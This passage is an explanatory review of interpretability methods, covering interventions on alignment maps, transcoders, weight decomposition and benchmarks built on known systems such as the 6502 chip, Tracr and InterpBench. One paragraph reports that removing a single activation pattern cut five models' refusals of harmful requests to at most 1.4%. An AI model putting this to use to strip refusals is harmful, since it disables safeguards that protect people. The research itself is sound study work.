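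Researchers could instead allow all maps and weigh accuracy against complexity. In the same language model, a map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, even before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The complexity needed for a good alignment therefore fell as the model learned, which reveals something about the model. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same dispute about probes, the classifiers that read information from activations, and never resolved it.

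A third option is to test whether the alignment still works on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. Their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. Such a test is sometimes impossible, as with XOR, where the map in the table already covers every input the task has.

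Geiger and colleagues favour this third approach, but they don't use it to decide what counts as running an algorithm. They accept that, with no limit on the map, a network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They argue that most of these algorithms explain very little, because people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't observed. For example, a child who judges pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches should also be able to judge pairs of arrows.

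Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with another circuit for the matching-pairs task. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂, so changing D₁ has no effect on the output. One can still recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. But imitating a change to B₁ requires replacing the rule that computes D₂ as well as changing a value. Someone might therefore hesitate to say that the circuit compares the two pairs and then combines the results. Geiger and colleagues attribute this hesitation to intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

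Evans's evidence from learning and loss also concerns cases beyond those already observed. We could build a map that assigns an axiom for each name to a speaker who had memorised 100 sentences. It would fit all the sentences they knew, but it would wrongly predict that they could understand new sentences as soon as they learned an eleventh name. Requiring an alignment to generalise would rule out this map, though we would still have to decide which new cases matter.

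### What a limited number of interventions can establish

Even with a fixed map, researchers can try only some of the possible interventions. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of which claims about mechanisms a limited number of experiments can certify. They count a claim as certified if the procedure used to assert it has at most a small chance, such as 5%, of asserting a false claim.

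Some experiments give no evidence about which algorithm a network runs. One example is a pair of networks with noisy units. In the recurrent network, each of four units computes the parity of the other three. The feed-forward network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. For a chosen input unit, output unit and delay of two steps, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single unit at the step in between distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. The match holds only for the chosen delay, so outputs at other times might also distinguish the networks.

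Even recordings of a network's units sometimes cannot show which algorithm it runs. In some parity networks with two unrecorded units, those units affect the recordings only through the product of two numbers that measure their reliability. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recordings last. Setting one of the unrecorded units to a chosen value removes the ambiguity.

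When an experiment does provide evidence, the number of trials it needs has a lower limit:

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the permitted chance of asserting a false claim. D measures how well an average trial distinguishes the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. For the pair of noisy networks, D is zero if the experimenter sees only the input and output at the chosen delay.

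Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true success rate is 95%, the formula gives a minimum of about 180 interventions. If it is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200, because the closest mechanism that would make the claim false is much more similar to the actual one. Certifying a true claim can therefore take more interventions than is practical.

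### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carry this information, the researchers had a network read three bits, replaced the values of some units with those from a run on three different bits, and then had it read three more bits. The swap succeeded if the network answered as though it had started with the other three bits.

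They defined a network's circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four. The size also depends on the threshold. During one network's training, the size dropped from four to three when the best set of three units passed 90%, although the network answered perfectly before and after.

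These results show that networks with the same accuracy can store the parity in different numbers of units, but not that they use different algorithms. All 30 might update the parity in the same way, and two networks with circuits of the same size might update it differently.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were to complete sentences with the right name, recall capital cities and answer multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of attention heads that carried the answer. They tested a set by replacing the outputs of its heads at the end of one prompt with those from a second prompt with a different answer. The swap succeeded if the model then ranked the second prompt's answer above the first's.

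Before the live tests, the researchers registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough for a 90% success rate", along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions for each. The number was within the predicted range in 89% of cases. The certified sets also passed the threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

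Researchers usually measure the success rate on a batch of prompts and report whether it passes the threshold. In tests on six smaller models, this method falsely reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000 when the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold.

One successful example is enough to show that some small set of heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set does requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues did both, using about 1,000 interventions to rule out all of a model's single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs. They established the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the smallest circuit had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same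 family.

### A sufficient set of parts and an algorithm

He and colleagues swapped the outputs of the attention heads directly, without training an alignment map. This avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a trained map can supply a computation that the model lacks. Swapping outputs directly can also locate a circuit more precisely than the experiments on XOR might suggest. In each of five models that had GPT-2's design and differed only in random seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold on the name task.

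But the certified claims are about which parts carry the answer by the end of the prompt, not how the model worked it out. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model might check the order of the names, as in Sutter and colleagues' algorithm, or look for the name that appears only once. Either way, some heads could carry "Mary" to the end of the prompt, and replacing their outputs would change the answer.

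The same is true of their audit of refusals. Five models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but at most 1.4% after a single pattern was removed from their activations. They needed only 120 to 200 live queries per model to certify that such a pattern existed. This is strong evidence that the refusals depend on the pattern, and it could be very useful for controlling them, but it doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request.

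Interventions could help with that question too, if researchers propose specific algorithms and find a swap after which those algorithms would produce different outputs. In the name example, they could use a sentence that names a third person, so that going by the order of the names and going by how often each appears no longer give the same answer, and then swap the activations that supposedly hold the order. A result that contradicts one algorithm would count against it, at least for that alignment map. To show that a model runs one algorithm and no other, researchers would have to rule out every rival, and nobody can list the rivals as He and colleagues listed the pairs of heads.

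## What goes wrong when the explanation is itself trained to match outputs?

Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, partly by studying a substitute for parts of the network that they had trained to reproduce those parts' outputs. The training specified what the substitute should output but not how it should compute it, so the substitute might work differently from the network it is supposed to explain.

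### How a transcoder replaces a layer

A typical layer of a language model has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes the information at each position in the text. The feedforward part's units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. More meaningful patterns are often spread over many units, and the effect of one such pattern on a later one depends on which units are on for a given input.

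To get around this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the feedforward part with a transcoder. This is a wider network with one hidden layer, whose units are called features. Only a few features should be active at once. For an input x, the transcoder computes:

- feature activations = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)
- predicted output = W_dec × feature activations + b_dec

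Each feature has an encoder vector in W_enc, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector in W_dec, which is what it adds to the output. Training minimises

‖layer's output − predicted output‖² + λ × (sum of feature activations)

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term refers to the original layer's units.

Once transcoders are in place, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position is a simple product:

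activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it from the weights alone.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such products to draw graphs of how a model reaches an answer. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they held the model's attention patterns fixed, calculated the effects of the active features on each other and on the next word, and discarded the least influential features. They labelled the remaining features by looking at text that activates them. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another runs from the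 name to features for basketball. Both paths support the answer "basketball". But the graph describes the substitute built from the transcoders, and the original model may work differently.

### A feature that the layer lacks

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when the original layer is very simple, though he presents the work as very preliminary. The layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each number x by adding two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x).

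In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the layer's own units.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in one case 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responded specifically to p and produced the whole output for it. In simplified form, its contribution to the first three outputs is

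(1, 1, 1) × max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

At p, the feature's activation is 1 and the output is correct, but the original layer has no unit for p and handles each number separately. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers have also shifted and no longer respond to p.

The error term doesn't favour this solution, because the ordinary features also give the right output for p. The sparsity penalty does favour it, because the ordinary solution needs three active features for p and the new one needs only one. If p makes up 5% of the data, the new feature reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1. Olah found that whether such a feature formed depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

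Real text also contains repeated passages, and a language model may well have memorised some of them. A feature for a memorised passage would then be faithful. But a transcoder can learn a feature for a repeated passage whether or not the model has memorised anything.

### Matching Jacobians

A small change to p reveals the difference. If the third number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer outputs 1, 1 and 0.9, but the feature for p outputs 0.9 three times. A layer's Jacobian lists how quickly each output changes with each input. At p, the Jacobians for the first three numbers are:

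| | Original layer: sensitivity to x₁, x₂, x₃ | Feature for p: sensitivity to x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Computing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation for a large layer, so he compared their effects on random directions, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. The feature for p disappeared, but the ordinary features for its three numbers remained slightly distorted.

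Jacobian matching still tests the input-output function, but it also covers small changes around each data point. It can't distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function everywhere, such as the networks F and G described earlier. It works well here because the function of a single ReLU layer can reveal a lot about the layer's weights.

Olah also points out that a transcoder could get around the sparsity penalty by using barely active features with large weights, which affect the Jacobian but add little to the penalty. A perfect match to the original model's Jacobian might not be desirable either. Many researchers think language models use the same units to represent several features, which is called superposition. The Jacobian would then include side effects of this sharing, which a good explanation should leave out.

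### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because one feature can write to several layers. To find out whether this leads to errors, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is either 1 or −1. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

- e = max(0, a − b − 1) and f = max(0, b − a − 1)
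- g = max(0, c − d − 1) and h = max(0, d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. So i is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs exactly on all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which i should be 1, and produced both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when a pair matched and set that pair's intermediate values to zero. A graph of this transcoder would show the inputs determining i directly, with no contribution from e, f, g or h.

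A simpler table of four features is enough for i alone. One feature is max(0, a − b + c − d − 3), and the other three reverse the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both. Their sum equals i on all 16 inputs. But for a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the table gives 0. If we intervene by setting e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer reads them, i always becomes 0 in the original network, but the table's answer doesn't change.

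The sparsity penalty favours the table because it increases only slightly when an already active feature writes to another layer. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for a feature grows with the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. The joined vector has length 1 if the feature writes with strength 1 to a single layer, and √4 = 2 if it writes with that strength to each of four layers. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so the extra decoders add even less to it. Penalising each layer separately would remove much of the advantage of using one feature for several layers.

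Letting features write to several layers is useful because models often maintain or amplify the same information through many layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omitted this interaction. They acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

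There is some indirect evidence of the same problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained similarly had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all the answer to the first two layers, but per-layer graphs spread the contributions fairly evenly across layers.

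The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The per-layer graph included a general mechanism for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing its features changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This suggests that the verb features contribute to the model's prediction, but nobody knows the correct circuit, so the cross-layer explanation could still be right. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma 2 also came from different developers, so differences in their training may explain part of the disagreement.

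### Checking a graph against the original model

Replacing one layer at a time limits how far a substitute can diverge from the original. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to use the same algorithm. A per-layer transcoder has only one round of features to match each layer's output. On the hand-built network, it calculated i from e, f, g and h, as the original does. But a substitute can still diverge within a single step, as in the absolute-value case.

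Tests on a known sparse computation provide some support for transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the vectors that a transcoder's features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors, where 1 means the same direction. A sparse autoencoder, which is a similar network trained to reproduce its own input, scored 0.465. Training a network to predict a layer's output from its input therefore seems to help, although the match is still far from perfect.

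In one check of their method, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward parts of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next word matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts, after they had excluded the easiest ones. For their graphs, they add a correction for the transcoder's error at each point, which guarantees that the outputs match exactly on the prompt being studied. This match is therefore not evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

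They therefore intervened on the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same change in the original model and its substitute. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Interventions also supported the main parts of the account of how Claude adds. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

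The successful interventions are weaker evidence than they may seem. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights, so only indirect effects through other features are a real test. Ameisen and colleagues also usually altered several features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level.

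Fixing the attention patterns also prevents the graphs from explaining why the model attends to one part of a prompt instead of another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to option B but didn't explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

### Features that copy the original units

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how well the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the layers they replace. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this came from features that closely copied a single unit of the original layer. Those features alone scored about 0.3, and the rest scored about 0.05.

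The features that copied units were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and most of the features that appeared in both were copies of units. Only about 22,000 of the million features in their largest transcoder also appeared in its counterpart. In one training setup, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting values.

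The original units also did better on a test of behaviour. When the researchers kept only a layer's most active units and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was less accurate. Transcoders therefore use some of their capacity for details that hardly affect the model's answers.

However, transcoders can pick out things that no single unit represents. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best unit almost never did. Because of superposition, a low Jacobian score doesn't prove that such features are unfaithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model uses them.

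They also tried starting each feature's encoder vector near a vector that describes an original unit. After training, 92% of encoder vectors were at least moderately aligned with a unit, up from 11%, with no loss of accuracy. But some features may have remained close to units only because training moved them so little.

### Splitting the original weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a model's own weight matrices into simple pieces instead of adding new units. Each piece reads one pattern of activations and writes another. Together with a small remainder, the pieces add up to the original weights. This decomposition could not add a hidden unit for Olah's repeated input, because the original layer has no such unit.

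There are still many ways to divide the weights, just as 10 can be 4 + 6 or 3 + 7. Training looks for a division in which the model needs as few pieces as possible at each position in the text. A second network predicts which pieces are needed, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must not change the model's output much. Removing them all at once is not a sufficient test, because two pieces might cancel each other, in which case removing either one alone would change the output even though removing both would not. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

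Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. In one example, the model had to close the angle bracket in "< u , v". A search that didn't test damaging combinations found 14 pieces that predicted the bracket correctly. When the researchers restored the other pieces in amounts chosen to disrupt the prediction, it failed completely. The 14 pieces showed some of the main pathways but left out much of the computation.

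The decomposition also has clear limits. With only the pieces it marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training computation. The output changed moderately after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, and beyond recognition after 160, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. When each was trained in its usual way, the decomposition used fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training objectives.

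Because the pieces are parts of the actual weights, researchers can test an interpretation by editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output so that the model tended to complete them with "o", as in ":o". They had chosen a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit. They also drew graphs of how strongly the pieces influence one another, but the graphs don't specify how the pieces combine, so nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone.

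## How do explanation methods fare on systems whose workings are known?

Researchers could tell that a cross-layer transcoder had misrepresented the hand-built XOR network because they knew every step of the network's computation. They can test explanation methods the same way on other systems that people already understand.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording recorded the state of every transistor for ten seconds as the simulated chip started up each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) with no one playing.

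Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this description.

One experiment disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then tested whether each game still drew its first picture.

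| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Disabling some of the 186 transistors in the second row stopped only Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", since it could suggest that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong. The game does need those transistors, but each one helps with some simple operation, such as addition, whatever program is running. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction in its start-up code. Disabling a transistor needed for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that used the same instruction.

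Recording activity without changing it was also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined were not directly connected with brightness, and suggest that the switching rates and the brightness both probably varied with the stage of the game.

Another method infers that one region of the chip influences another if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method missed the influence in the opposite direction, and when it ran Donkey Kong, the method linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

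Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but someone who found only these would not know that the chip fetches and carries out instructions. Without the list of known signals, Jonas and Kording might not have recognised the patterns.

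The chip differs from a brain in many ways, and starting three games uses only some of its functions. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. People who study language models can come closer to isolating one operation, because they choose the prompts and can swap activations between them. But they also sometimes infer a part's function from the behaviour that fails without it. This inference went wrong on the chip even though every measurement was exact.

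### A program compiled into a transformer

The 6502 is very different from a neural network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so the transformer's workings are known. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to resemble what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input.

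This program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")`
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`

The first line sets `is_x` to 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other letter. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

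Tracr first determines which variables depend on which and what values each can take. It translates each operation into a block of weights. An operation that treats every position separately, like the first line, becomes a feedforward (MLP) layer. Selecting positions and averaging their values, as in the other two lines, becomes an attention head. Tracr then arranges the blocks in layers so that each variable is computed before another block uses it.

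The blocks communicate through the residual stream, a list of activations at each position that every layer can read and add to. Tracr reserves separate directions in this space for each variable. In this model, the list has 14 numbers. Twelve hold information about the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. For the input "xacx", the model computes:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
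| `is_x`, from the first feedforward layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the "c", the attention head gives equal weight to the first three positions and averages 1, 0 and 0. The model's other two layers do nothing and are there only because its design alternates attention and feedforward layers. Anyone who tests an explanation method on this model can check whether the method finds these two steps in this order.

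RASP is awkward to write, which limits how many test models researchers can produce. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of them correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. They ran every program and its transformer on 1,000 inputs to check that the outputs were right. Most of the programs are short, with three to ten RASP operations.

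Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more like trained ones, which pack more information into fewer activations. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream, penalising wrong outputs and differences between the layers' activations and those of the original model. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost always right, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original marks each number's place in the sorted list by switching on one of several activations, whereas the compressed model seems to use the size of a single activation. The compiler's description was therefore partly wrong for the compressed model, even though only one matrix had been trained.

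### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces a network by gradient descent while controlling some of its intermediate steps. The developer starts with a program and chooses which parts of the network should hold each of the program's variables. During training, the same interchange intervention replaces one variable in both the program and the network with its value from another input. Any difference between the two outputs adds to the loss, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. Distributed alignment search adjusts, instead of the weights, the mapping between the program's variables and parts of the network.

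This doesn't stop other parts of the network from influencing the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2. Suppose its one variable is 3x, and a network has three units:

- u = 3x, which we assign to the variable
- v = x and w = −x, which we assign to nothing
- output = u + v + w + 2

For the base input 1, the output is 5. If we give u its value from the source input 4, the output becomes 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the program predicts. The same is true for any base and source, so training does not penalise this network. But if we give v its source value instead, the output changes from 5 to 8, although v is supposed to have no role.

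Gupta and colleagues therefore developed a strict version that also swaps activations belonging to no variable and penalises the network if the output changes. This would penalise v and w. In a later version, they swapped a random half of the unassigned parts at once, to discourage parts from acting as backups for one another.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers built with the strict version of this training method. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs compiled with Tracr, including 59 programs from TracrBench. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for completing sentences with the right name. In the main 16 networks, swapping a part outside the circuit almost never changed the answer, but it often did in networks trained without the strict penalty.

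InterpBench's weights also look more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of three versions of the program that calculates the fraction of "x"s. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the InterpBench version was 0.16 from an ordinary trained network, and the Tracr version was 6.87 from it.

We know less about an InterpBench network than about a compiled one, because the training fixes which attention heads and feedforward layers hold each variable, but not how they encode it or how a head calculates it. InterpBench can therefore test whether a method finds the right parts, but it is less useful for checking an account of what happens inside them.

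### How methods for finding circuits scored

Many researchers test their methods on circuits that other people have found in trained models. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, compares a new method's results with published circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 small. The published circuits may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of GPT-2 outside the published circuit for completing names had larger effects than some parts inside it. Swapping the first feedforward layer changed nearly every answer. That layer isn't in the circuit because the original researchers didn't study it, so a method that correctly included it would score lower.

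On the 16 main InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues could compare each method's results with circuits they had built in. They tested five methods:

- ACDC, described earlier, which replaces connections one at a time.
- Two versions of subnetwork probing, which use gradient descent to learn which components or connections to keep.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the replacements at once.
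- EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over several points.

Each method has a setting that makes it keep more or fewer connections. A method scores 1 if, as it keeps more connections, it includes all the true ones before any false ones, and about 0.5 if it chooses at random. ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP with integrated gradients. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen plain EAP score about 91% of the time. ACDC also clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects components, whereas earlier tests, mostly on circuits found by people, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

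Plain EAP may have done poorly partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They continued training until every swap in their tests gave the right result. By then the gradients were very small, which could make gradient-based methods less accurate.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't change any activations. It records a network's activations on many inputs and fits a linear formula that predicts each component from as few earlier components as possible. Yin and colleagues counted the errors in the resulting circuits for the same 16 networks and the name task. The method was about as accurate as EAP with integrated gradients and needed much less computation. On the 6502, inferring influence from recorded activity had given a mixture of right and wrong links. The newer method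 has an advantage there because it allows only earlier layers to influence later ones, which rules out many false connections.

### When the right circuit gets a worse score

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the scores they use to choose between circuits. To compute the usual score, they replace the signals from everything outside a circuit and measure how close the outputs stay to the full network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score ranks the better of two equal-sized circuits higher.

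They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions by swapping some connections for others. They judged which of two circuits was better by how often each gave the same answer as the full network on new inputs, always replacing signals from outside the circuit with signals from other inputs. They then calculated the usual score with three kinds of replacement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons between a known circuit and an altered one in which the worse circuit got the better score.

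| Task | Signals from other inputs | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a list by its largest item | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reverse a list | 1.7 | 1.1 | 36.7 |
| Swap neighbouring items | 1.1 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Return only the last item | 5.0 | 15.6 | 77.2 |

The errors with zeros were sometimes very large. On the task of swapping neighbouring items, the circuits that the score wrongly ranked higher matched the full network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than those it ranked lower. The known circuits all matched at least 97% of the time, so the low-agreement circuits must have been altered.

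When the task was scaling a list, the score got every comparison with the known circuit right but misranked between 4.5% and 18.2% of pairs in which both circuits were altered. This matters because a search usually involves choosing between imperfect circuits.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. Replacing the outside signals gives the remaining parts inputs that they may never receive in the intact network, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work on those inputs. Restoring some of the original signals changed the scores so that the better circuit ranked higher in 96 of 100 selected cases.

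Their standard for a better circuit is also a test of outputs under replacement, so it doesn't directly measure which circuit is closer to the mechanism. They also made the altered circuits at random, and a good search might avoid the worst of them. But among circuits that four automated methods found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit still scored better in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, even with signals from other inputs.

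Gupta and colleagues had already found that a known circuit can fail a standard test. In their network for computing the fraction of "x"s, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. None of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value, though 84% stayed within 0.25. Training had swapped only one outside part at a time, so replacing them all may have produced activations that the rest of the network had never received. In some networks, setting a single outside part to zero had large effects, because training allows these parts to add a constant amount to the output and zeroing them removes it. They also acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct.

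### Tidy networks and trained ones

A method that works on compiled transformers may still fail on a language model. In a compiled transformer, most weights are zero and each variable has its own directions, so a method could succeed by relying on these properties. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that uses a wider range of models and tasks, likewise notes that tasks with known circuits are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand.

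InterpBench provides some evidence that explanation methods do better on neater networks. For almost every task, ACDC was at least as good at finding the right components in the Tracr version as in the more realistic one. Its accuracy could easily fall further on a language model, which does many tasks with the same weights, while each InterpBench network does only one. InterpBench networks also have a well-defined circuit because their training penalised anything else. An ordinary network may not divide as cleanly into parts, in which case even a perfect method for finding such circuits would find none.

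A method's failure on a known system is often more informative than its success. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so compiled models are suitable for testing methods, though too unrealistic for developing them. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that methods that can't find accurate circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

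This is a reasonable default but has exceptions. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on a property that real models have and compiled models lack. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are designed to separate many features that share the same activations. Gupta and colleagues didn't test them on InterpBench because its networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

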